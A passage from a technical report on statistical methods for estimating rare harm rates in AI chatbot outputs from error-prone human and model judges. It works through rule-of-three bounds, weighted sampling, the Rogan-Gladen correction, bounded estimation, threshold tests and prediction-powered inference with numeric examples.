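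Neither figure gives the false positive rate for severe ratings, which would have to be extremely low for the published rate of 0.076% to be reliable. Opus rated only the 7.35% of conversations that Haiku had kept. If it wrongly rated just 1% of those as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.07%, nearly all of the published figure. Fifty conversations could not rule this out even if they were a random sample and Opus had made no false positives, because the upper bound on the false positive rate would still be about 6%.

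Sharma and colleagues also tested Haiku's screening on 5,000 conversations from the feedback data. Haiku removed 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Because the test compared Haiku with Opus rather than with people, it could not reveal harm that both models missed. Haiku kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations but only 7.35% of the main sample, which suggests that the feedback data differ from ordinary traffic and that error rates from one may not hold for the other.

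The researchers had even less human evidence for "actualized" harm, where a user appears to have acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on "a handful" of positive examples. They argue that this gives reasonable assurance of a low false positive rate, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many when they ran it on the larger dataset.

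The flagged-rate equation shows that this argument is partly right. False alarms can't exceed the total number of flags. Opus flagged actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, so its false positive rate on this traffic can be at most about 0.048%. But that limit is as large as the flagged rate itself, so it does not show that most of the roughly 720 flags were right. It also says nothing about misses. Each row of this table would produce a flagged rate of 0.048%:

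| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.053% |
| 90% | 0.043% | 10% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0.48% |

The harm rate in the last row is 90 times the rate in the middle row. The published 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only the uncertainty from sampling conversations.

A positive result for a rare condition can be more likely false than true, even when the test has a low false positive rate. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a new test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies without a positive result when it flagged Casey, the daughter of one of the paper's authors. If the test never gave false positives, Casey had the disorder. But by the rule of three, the false positive rate could have been as high as 3 in 13,000, and at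 that rate the chance that she had the disorder was only 1.7%.

To narrow this range, Smith and colleagues combined the 13,000 results with a rough prior estimate that one healthy baby in 1,000 would test positive. They calculated a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. Other reasonable prior estimates would have given about 1% or 11%. Follow-up tests showed that she did not have it.

Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actualized harm are probably a lower bound, because many users who regret following the chatbot's advice never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the rates are a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. A third classifier, for distorted value judgements, shows how uncertain the number of missed cases is. The researchers found no positive examples to test it on, and it then flagged none of the 1.5 million conversations.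 Its false positive rate must be tiny, but a classifier that could not detect this harm at all would also have flagged none.

If privacy rules had allowed it, people could have measured precision by reading 200 of the 720 flagged conversations. Reading 200 random unflagged conversations would not have settled how many harmful ones were missed. Even if none of the 200 were harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate among unflagged conversations would be 1.5%, about 30 times the rate at which conversations were flagged.

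Some of the study's comparisons depend less on exact error rates. Opus flagged moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. Its false positive rate on software conversations must therefore be below about 1%. If the rate were similar for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, false positives could explain at most about one of the eight percentage points. But Opus may make more mistakes on personal topics, which people could test by checking flagged conversations from both groups.

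### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI faced the same difficulty with even more users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

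OpenAI warns in the post that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low rates and that the estimates may change materially. It explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post does not give the false positive rate or sensitivity behind the estimates, so readers cannot tell how large these errors are.

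A detector can be precise for messages but imprecise for users, so a team that reports a share of users has to check its labels for users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, that each user sends 50 messages a week, and that one flagged message is enough to count the user. A tenth of the flagged messages would be wrong. But these false alarms would fall on different people, about 0.05% of all users, and would account for roughly five in seven of the flagged users. The correct flags would be concentrated among fewer people, each with many flagged messages.

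The post also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so their agreement doesn't show how well anyone can recognise psychosis or suicidal intent in a user's messages, or how reliable the estimates above are.

Having clinicians label a random sample of users would not easily solve the problem. If 0.07% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, and clinicians wrongly saw those signs in 1% of the other users, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 14 to one. Even if other clinicians rechecked every positive label, the sample would need thousands of users to include a handful of real cases.

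OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations that it selects because they are likely to produce bad responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automatic graders scored the new version of GPT-5 as complying with the desired behaviour 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Failures are common enough in such a test that a false positive rate of 0.1% would hardly matter. But as OpenAI notes, the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

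### How Pinterest samples rare violations

Pinterest also measures rare harm in ordinary use. Its harm rate is the share of a day's views that go to content violating a policy. A few thousand randomly chosen views might include almost no violations, so Dobi and colleagues sample suspicious content more often and then correct the estimate for this.

Each item has a risk score from one of Pinterest's existing safety models. The system gives the item a weight of

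views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

and the chance of drawing the item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so an item with twice the views or about twice the score is twice as likely to be drawn. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a very low score has some chance of selection.

A language model then labels the sampled items. The risk score affects an item's chance of being sampled but not its label. The system divides each item's views by its chance of selection, adds up the results, and calculates what share of the total comes from violating items. An item that was nine times as likely to be drawn as another counts one ninth as much per view, which corrects for the oversampling.

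For example, suppose we sample responses instead of views, and 1,000 of a million responses are harmful. A cheap classifier gives 100,000 responses a high risk score, including 900 of the harmful ones. If each high-scoring response gets a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1, the two groups have the same total weight, so 4,000 draws will include about 2,000 from each.

The 2,000 sampled high-scoring responses should include about 18 harmful ones, while a simple random sample of 4,000 would include about four. Each high-scoring response in the sample represents 50 responses (100,000 / 2,000), and each of the others represents 450 (900,000 / 2,000). If people find 18 harmful responses in the high-scoring sample and none in the low-scoring sample, the estimate is 18 × 50 = 900 harmful responses, or 0.09% of the total. About one time in five, the low-scoring sample will contain at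 least one harmful response, and each one adds 450 to the estimate. Over many samples, the estimates average 1,000, the true number.

Unequal weights also have a cost, because a few items with large weights can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures this cost. If *a* is the number of responses that each sampled response represents,

effective sample size = (sum of *a*)² / (sum of *a*²).

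The effective sample size here is 1,000,000² / (2,000 × 50² + 2,000 × 450²), or about 2,440. For measuring something unrelated to the risk score, such as average response length, the 4,000 weighted draws would be only about as precise as 2,440 simple random draws.

For rare harm, the extra harmful items more than make up for this loss. The standard error of the harm rate is 0.030 percentage points with the weighted sample and 0.050 with a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 11,000 items to match the weighted 4,000. The effective sample size does not reflect this gain because it depends only on the weights, not on which items are harmful. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues also monitor the number of violations in the sample.

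Sampling suspicious items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. The parameter γ sets how strongly the sampling favors items with high risk scores. Raising γ from 0, which ignores the risk score, to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. With γ at 4, about 20% of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of draws, so a few low-scoring items with very large weights determined the result.

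A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the simulated scores much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 63% wider. In actual use, weighting by the risk score as well as by views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the three policies they report.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply the same principle to generating text. They make a small story-writing model produce unusual stories more often, then weight each story by how much less likely the original model was to write it. One aim is to estimate how often the original model writes something very hard to read. A formula can score readability, so they can examine millions of stories without human labels. Using the method to study harmful responses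 would still require reliable labels.

Weighted sampling helps only to a limited extent when the budget is 400 human checks. In the invented example, the 400 would include on average about two harmful responses instead of 0.4, and the standard error would be 0.095 percentage points, almost as large as the harm rate of 0.1%. Pinterest gets precise daily estimates because a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy, which reduces sampling error but brings back labelling error.

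Before the team publishes a new measure, it compares the model's labels with those of policy experts and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. On one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer did, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. Switching from Gemini to Claude could therefore make harm appear to fall even if nothing on the platform had changed.

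Once a measure is running, people check a random part of each day's sample to find errors on current content. If the estimated harm rate jumps, the team reruns the labels and sends experts the violations that most affect the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that the false positives are usually borderline cases and rarely innocent content. Such cases may still matter to users, but counting them as violations inflates the harm rate under the written policy.

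Pinterest normally publishes the rate without correcting it for the model's errors. As a rule of thumb, it applies a correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 30,000 harmless items, all correctly passed, to show that the model is below the threshold. Dobi and colleagues therefore base the size of their human checks on the number of harmless items they need. They keep the actual harm rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close any policy is to the threshold.

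## Correcting a harm rate for the judge's known errors

A team that knows how often its judge errs can estimate the harm rate from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists do the same with screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction, which estimates how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies this correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval.

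### The Rogan-Gladen correction

As before, the flagged rate is the sensitivity times the harm rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of harmless responses. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives

flagged rate − false positive rate = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × harm rate,

and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

harm rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

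The numerator is the judge's flag rate on all responses minus the flag rate it would have if every response were harmless. The denominator is its flag rate on harmful responses minus its flag rate on harmless ones. In the first table of invented counts, the judge flagged 3.0% of responses, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. The formula gives (3.0 − 2.2) / (80 − 2.2), or 1.0%, which is the true rate.

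If the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero. Such a judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its flagged rate is the same whatever the harm rate and can't be used to recover it. If the judge is only slightly better, the correction greatly magnifies any error in the flagged rate. The crowd workers in Jo and colleagues' YouTube study flagged 74.9% of harmful videos and 71.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. With that gap, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes an error of about 26 points in the corrected rate. GPT-4-Turbo had a gap of 39 points on the same videos, so the same error would become 2.6 points.

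Even a good judge causes trouble when harm is rare, because the numerator is then a small difference between two small numbers.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of 100,000 responses. On a separate set of human-labelled items, it catches 79% of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1.2% of 300 harmless ones. The corrected harm rate is (3.0 − 1.2) / (79 − 1.2), or 2.3%. The textbook interval for the flagged rate, 2.9% to 3.1%, does not contain this estimate.

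All three inputs come from samples, and each adds uncertainty. Let *F* be the flagged rate among *N* responses, *s* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ harmful items, *f* the false positive rate measured on *m*₀ harmless items, and *h* the corrected harm rate. Its standard error is

√( *F*(1 − *F*)/*N* + (1 − *h*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ) / (*s* − *f*).

The first term under the root is the uncertainty that comes from which responses happen to be in the benchmark. The second comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, and it is multiplied by (1 − *h*)² because false alarms arise only among harmless responses. The third comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity, and *h*² makes it tiny when harm is rare. Dividing by *s* − *f* enlarges the total when the judge distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless responses.

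| Source of uncertainty | Items | 95% margin if it were the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark responses | 100,000 | ±0.14 points |
| False positive rate | 300 | ±1.55 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 | ±0.24 points |
| All three together | | ±1.57 points |

The interval therefore runs from about 0.7% to 3.9%, and nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate. A rate of 1.2% on 300 items is only three or four false positives. The corrected harm rate would be 2.6% with three false positives, 2.1% with four, and exactly zero with nine.

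More judge labels would not help, since even an unlimited number would leave the margin at almost 1.57 points. Having people label ten times as many harmful items would reduce it only to 1.55 points. But if people label 3,000 harmless items instead of 300, and the judge still wrongly flags 1.2% of them, the margin falls to about 0.6 points and the interval becomes 1.7% to 2.9%.

This plain interval can understate the uncertainty in the false positive rate. If the judge makes no false alarms on the 300 harmless items, *f*(1 − *f*) is zero, and the formula treats the false positive rate as known perfectly, although by the rule of three it could still be as high as 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends an adjusted interval, which adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each class of checked items, makes a similar small adjustment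 to the flagged rate, and shifts the centre slightly. In the example, this raises the estimated false positive rate from 1.2% to 1.5% and gives an interval of about 0.1% to 3.7%. The lower limits from the two methods differ sevenfold, which suggests how little we can learn from 300 harmless items.

The researchers tested the adjusted interval in simulations with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, using 1,000 test items and 200 checked ones. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. At all but a few of those rates, the uncorrected interval almost never did. They also tested the adjusted interval on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. For six models, it contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but it was 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.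 Neither test had a false positive rate near 1%, where the result depends on a handful of false alarms.

### Dividing the checks between harmful and harmless items

Since the two error rates contribute so unequally to the uncertainty, an even split of the checks is wasteful. For a judge that is usually right on both classes, the paper derives this approximate rule for the shortest interval:

harmless checks / harmful checks = (1/*F* − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate),

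where the miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. In the example, the ratio is 32.3 × √(1.2/21), or about 7.7, so 400 checks would cover 46 harmful items and 354 harmless ones.

The team does not know the two error rates, so it first estimates them from a small pilot, such as ten items of each class, again adding one right and one wrong verdict to each class so that neither rate is zero. It then uses the rule to divide the rest of the budget. Ten harmless items are far too few to estimate a false positive rate of 1.2%, but the split does not need to be precise. If the judge passes all ten harmless items and catches eight of the ten harmful ones, the rule gives 20 harmful checks and 380 harmless ones, and the interval is less than 1% wider than with 46 and 354.

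| Use of 400 checks | Harmful items | Harmless items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 200 | 200 | ±1.9 points |
| Split in the example | 100 | 300 | ±1.6 points |
| Split by the rule | 46 | 354 | ±1.5 points |
| Random responses, judge ignored | about 9 | about 391 | ±1.5 points |

The last row is a plain count of harmful responses among 400 randomly chosen ones. It is as precise as the best corrected estimate and may require far fewer labels. People have to label responses to find the harmful ones, and at a harm rate of 2.3% they would have to label about 2,000 random responses to find 46. Choosing the split makes sense only for a team that already has a stock of labelled items or can find likely harmful ones without relying on the judge, because picking them from the judge's own flags would produce a measured sensitivity of 100%.

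The paper works out when the corrected estimate is more precise than a plain human count. Suppose that people check a large random sample, that judge labels are unlimited, and that the judge is equally accurate on both classes:

| Judge's accuracy on each class | Harm rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

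None of the seven judges the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat a human count, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For harm rates well below 1%, even 99% accuracy is too low.

The correction also works for benchmarks with several grades of severity. The team estimates how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade, then solves a set of equations instead of one. In a simulation of 1,000 items with six grades and a judge biased towards the middle ones, the judge gave one middle grade to 312 items on average when the true number was 250. The correction, based on 200 checked items, reduced this to 265. Six grades require estimates of 30 separate error rates, so a team may have to merge rare grades first.

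### When the error rates carry over

If the checks come from the benchmark itself, the correction may add nothing. In the earlier example with 200 flagged and 200 unflagged checks, the weighted count was 2,285 harmful responses. Putting the weighted sensitivity and false positive rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same number. The formula is more useful when a team has measured the judge on one set of items and wants to apply the results to another without collecting new human labels. This requires the judge to err at the same rates on both sets.

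That assumption can still hold when the checked set and the benchmark have different shares of harmful items. In the example, 25% of the checked items are harmful, compared with 2.3% of the benchmark. In the checked set, about 96% of the judge's flags are right and 6.6% of the items it passes are harmful. A team that applied these two percentages to the benchmark would estimate a harm rate of 9.3%. Sensitivity and false positive rate avoid this problem because each describes the judge's behaviour within one class, which doesn't depend on how many items are in that class.

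The researchers confirmed this in a simulation. They held the true rate in the test set at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the checked set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but four alternatives did not, including the basic estimator from prediction-powered inference, a method of combining human and automatic labels.

The correction fails when the items within a class change. If the new harmful responses are subtler than the old ones, the judge's sensitivity falls. If the new harmless responses discuss more dangerous topics, its false positive rate rises. *Remembering More, Risking More*, which tested agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, shows how large the resulting error can be. Without memory, the judge had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 4.5%. With memory, it flagged 33.6% of responses. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured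 without memory gives 32.0%, but people found harm in only 20.7%. The correction removed only about 1.5 of the 13 percentage points of error because the judge's false positive rate had risen to 16.5%.

A new system therefore needs new checks, especially on harmless responses. If a known feature of the response, such as its length, affects the judge's error rates, the paper suggests measuring those rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This multiplies the number of checks because each group needs its own harmless items, and a few hundred were barely enough for one group.

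The other main assumption is that the human labels are right. Mistakes among the items labeled harmless change the corrected rate most. Suppose that two of these 300 items are harmful responses that the annotators missed and the judge flagged. They count as false positives. With correct labels, the judge's false positive rate would be about 0.5%, and the corrected harm rate would be 3.1% instead of 2.3%. By contrast, if ten of the 100 items labeled harmful are harmless responses that the judge rightly passed, its sensitivity is really 88%, and the corrected rate falls only to 2.1%.

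A second person should therefore relabel the few items that the judge flagged and the first annotator called harmless, without knowing which labels are in dispute.

### Estimates below zero

The corrected harm rate is negative when the flagged rate is lower than the measured false positive rate. If the same judge flagged only 1.0% of another 100,000 responses, the estimate would be (1.0 − 1.2) / (79 − 1.2), or about −0.26%, which is impossible for a harm rate.

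Chance alone may explain the negative corrected rate. With 300 harmless checks, the plain interval runs from −1.8% to 1.3%, so the data are compatible with any harm rate up to about 1.3%. If the team had measured the same 1.2% false positive rate on 30,000 harmless items, the interval would run from −0.44% to −0.08%, and sampling error would be an unlikely explanation. It would be more likely that the judge makes fewer false alarms on the new responses than on the checked ones, or that some of the human labels are wrong.

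Replacing a negative estimate with zero hides this warning and biases averages upward. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1% and many teams each measure this judge's false positive rate on 300 harmless items. About half will get a negative estimate of the harm rate. If they all replace these with zero, their average will be nearly 0.4%, almost four times the true rate. The same bias arises when one benchmark averages corrected rates over a dozen hazard categories, each with its own small set of checks.

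*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* truncates its adjusted interval at 0% and 100%. This is reasonable for an interval, since no harm rate can fall outside that range, but a team should still publish the untruncated estimate.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

Very small samples can produce implausible estimates of the judge's error rates, such as a false positive rate of zero, which then distort the corrected harm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this distortion by estimating the harm rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within bounds.

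Their starting point is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. For a checked item, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | *h* × *s* | *h* × (1 − *s*) |
| Harmless | (1 − *h*) × *f* | (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*) |

The judge either flags an unchecked item, with probability *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*, or does not flag it. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observed outcomes, and a computer searches for the values of *h*, *s* and *f* that make it largest.

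Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method also uses the share of checked items that are harmful, so the checks must be a random sample of the same responses. In the running example, with a harm rate of 2.3% and 400 random checks, the researchers' large-sample formula gives a margin of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a human count alone.

Shen and colleagues also bound each error rate, using a 75% credible interval calculated from the checked items. This interval contains the rate with 75% probability, given the data and the assumption that every value was equally likely beforehand. If the judge wrongly flags four of 300 harmless items, the bounds on its false positive rate are about 0.9% and 2.5%. When the human-checked sample and the flagged rate seem to conflict, a fit without bounds can reconcile them by changing the error rates a lot, but the bounded fit has to change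 the harm rate instead.

Bounds make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true error rates lie outside them, which will happen fairly often with 75% intervals. For a simplified version that fixes both error rates at assumed values, Shen and colleagues prove that collecting more data shrinks the benefit but never removes the bias. The method is therefore most useful when there are few human labels. They also show that, at a harm rate of 1%, a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity.

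They tested the method on two datasets that people had already labelled in full, hiding most of the labels and comparing each estimate with the rate in the whole dataset. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, they estimated how often a small toxicity classifier was wrong. The bounds reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by up to about 9% compared with the other methods. A team with 100 labels would get a similar reduction by adding roughly ten more. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error further, by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarcest.

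The results are much less encouraging when harm is rare. In one simulation, the true harm rate was 1%, the judge correctly labeled 99% of harmful items and 99% of harmless ones, and there were 10,000 judge labels. With 100 human checks, the estimates averaged 1.8%. Their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 7.7 percentage points, so some of the 1,000 runs must have been wrong by more than 30 points. Counting the harmful items among the 100 checks would have given a typical error of one point. At a harm rate of 2%, the bounded method did slightly better than counting, with a typical error of 1.2 points compared with 1.4.

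Shen and colleagues note that the data identify the error rates only weakly when few of the checked items come from one class. At a harm rate of 1%, more than a third of samples of 100 contain no harmful items. In those samples, the bounds on sensitivity come entirely from the starting assumption. They run from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes this judge's true sensitivity of 99%.

### Testing whether harm is below a threshold

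Before releasing a system, for example, a team may only need to know whether its harm rate is below a limit set in advance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the harm rate is at or above the limit and certifies the system only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. It is designed to certify an unsafe system at most 5% of the time.

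The test converts the limit on the harm rate, *α*, into the flagged rate that the judge would produce at that limit, *f* + (*s* − *f*)*α*. It then subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which allows for the same three sources of uncertainty as the corrected interval. The system passes if its flagged rate is below the result.

In the running example, a harm rate limit of 5% corresponds to a flagged rate of 1.2% + 77.8% × 0.05, or 5.1%. The safety margin is about 1.0 percentage points, so the cut-off is a flagged rate of about 4.0%. The judge flagged 3.0%, so the system passes. With a limit of 3%, the cut-off would be 2.5% and the system would fail, even though its estimated harm rate is 2.3%. The lowest limit it could pass is about 3.6%. If people had checked 3,000 harmless items instead of 300, the system would also pass at 3%.

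Feng and colleagues emphasise that their guarantee accounts for a limited number of checks, but their theorem allows some extra error, which shrinks only as the numbers of checked harmful and harmless items grow, so the 5% is approximate. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the checked set is extremely small. They also advise against choosing the judge on the same items used to measure its error rates, because the chosen judge's error rates will tend to look lower than they are.

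The test isn't always better than having people label a random sample and ignoring the judge. With many checks and even more judge labels, it is more likely to pass a safe system only if

(*s* − *f*)² > ( *α*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*h* + (1 − *α*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*) ) / ( *h*(1 − *h*) ).

With a limit of 5% and a harm rate of 2.3%, the left-hand side is 0.61 for the judge in the example and the right-hand side is 1.28, so the human-only test would be the better choice.

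In experiments on Jigsaw, SafeRLHF and a set of offensive tweets, the test broadly kept false certifications to the intended 5%. It passed acceptable systems much more often than the human-only test did when the judge was good, but lost this advantage when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better. None performed nearly as well as a version of the test that was given the judge's true error rates. In the running example, knowing those rates would cut the margin around the corrected harm rate from 1.57 to 0.14 percentage points.

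Feng and colleagues also tried assuming that the judge's error rates fell within ranges chosen in advance, which helped most when people had checked fewer than 50 items. But their narrowest ranges were centred on the judge's real error rates, which a team would not know, and a wrong range can increase the number of unsafe systems that pass.

One of their examples shows how a small sample can mislead the judge-based test. A classifier mislabelled 41% of the tweets, above the 30% limit, so it should have failed. People checked 25 of its labels and found eight mistakes. The judge flagged all eight but also flagged nine of the 17 correct labels, a false positive rate of 53%. On the large set, the judge flagged only 44.7% of the labels, below the cut-off of 46.3%, so the test certified the classifier. With another sample of 25, the human-only test wrongly certified the classifier and the judge-based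 test did not.

The Rogan-Gladen formula would have exposed the problem in the first sample. It gives an error rate of (44.7 − 52.9) / (100 − 52.9), or about −17%, which is impossible. A team should calculate the corrected rate before relying on the test, because a system should not pass a safety threshold based on such an estimate.

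## Combining human and automatic labels in one estimate

The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, and a few hundred checks rarely measure both well when harm is rare. A team that can draw its checks at random from the benchmark itself needs neither rate, only the difference between the judge's average and the human average. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach and extended it from averages to medians and regressions. The version for averages is older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

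### The judge's average plus a correction

The judge labels every response, and people label a random sample of them. The estimated harm rate is

judge's flagged rate on all responses + (human rate in the sample − judge's flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose 400 random checks from the running example happen to include 16 flagged responses instead of the expected 12. People find harm in 10 of those 16 and in 2 of the other 384. The human labels alone give an estimate of 12 out of 400, or 3.0%. But the judge flagged 4.0% of the sample and 3.0% of the benchmark, so harmful responses are probably more common in the sample than in the full benchmark. The combined estimate is 3.0 + (3.0 − 4.0), or 2.0%.

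The judge's flagged rate enters this formula twice, once added and once subtracted. If the items checked by people are a random sample, the two rates are equal on average, so they cancel and leave the human rate. This is true of any judge, however bad. If a judge flagged everything, the formula would give 100% + (human rate − 100%), which is the human rate.

The judge has to be fixed before people label the sample. If a team rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 400 human labels, the gap between judge and people will look smaller on those 400 responses than it is on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the intervals too narrow. Labels used to improve the judge should therefore come from a different sample.

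An unbiased estimate is right on average over many samples, but any one estimate can still be far off. With *n* human checks and *N* judge labels, the standard error is

√( variance of (human label − judge label)/*n* + variance of judge label/*N* ).

For yes-or-no labels, the variance of the difference is the share of responses on which people and the judge disagree, minus the square of the gap between their two rates. In the running example, the weighted checks give an estimated harm rate of 2.285%, with 1,200 false alarms and 485 misses among the 100,000 responses. People and the judge therefore disagree on 1.685% of responses, and their rates differ by 0.715 percentage points, so the variance is 0.01685 − 0.00715², or 0.0168. Dividing this by 400 and adding the tiny second term gives a 95% margin of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone.

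A poor judge widens the interval. If the judge flagged responses by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin would be 5.1 points. Even the judge in the report's first table, which caught 80% of harmful responses but was right on only 27% of its flags, would increase the margin with 400 checks from 1.0 to 1.5 points.

### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

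human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample).

With λ = 0 the formula ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the bracket averages zero. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

λ = covariance of human and judge labels / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge labels).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, when *N* is much larger than *n*, the best weight is the judge's precision minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. In the running example, that is 0.60 − 0.005, or about 0.6. The basic method beats human labels alone only if this weight is above one half. When harm is rare, that requires more than about half of the judge's flags to be right.

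In the sample with 16 flagged responses, the weight is 10/16 − 2/384, or 0.62, and the tuned estimate is 3.0 + 0.62 × (3.0 − 4.0), or 2.4%. Applying the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged responses to the whole benchmark gives the same number, since 3% × 62.5% + 97% × 0.52% = 2.4%. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned method is equivalent to measuring harm separately in the two groups and weighting each by its share of the whole benchmark.

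How much the judge helps depends on the correlation between its labels and the human ones. In the running example, 1.8% of responses are both harmful and flagged. If the labels were unrelated, the figure would be 2.285% × 3%, or 0.069%. The covariance is the difference, 0.0173, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = 0.0173 / √(0.0223 × 0.0291) = 0.68.

With plenty of judge labels, tuning multiplies the variance by one minus the squared correlation between judge and human labels. At a correlation of 0.68, the 400 checks give the same precision as 400 / (1 − 0.68²), or about 740, random checks without a judge.

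| Use of 400 checks | 95% margin | Equivalent number of random human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.6 points | 340 |
| Random sample, human labels alone | ±1.5 points | 400 |
| Random sample, basic method | ±1.3 points | 530 |
| Random sample, tuned method | ±1.1 points | 740 |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged, weighted | ±1.0 points | 910 |
| 71 flagged and 329 unflagged, weighted | ±0.8 points | 1,290 |

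The estimates in the last two rows are better because the team uses the judge's labels both to choose which items people check and to adjust the result. With 200 checks in each group, the estimate is 2.3%, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that part of the ranking of the first four methods holds generally. In large samples, when the human-checked items are drawn at random from the benchmark, the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Under the same conditions, no method that uses only the human and judge labels can improve on the tuned method, and the maximum likelihood method from the previous section matches it. The rank of human labels alone varies, because a bad judge can make the basic method worse than ignoring the judge.

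Their test on real data is less encouraging. They took users' votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, used about a tenth of the votes as the human sample, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the basic method, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Using only the 41 to 49 votes in the human sample would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so ignoring the judges would have worked at least as well as the tuned method.

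### One harmful response among 200

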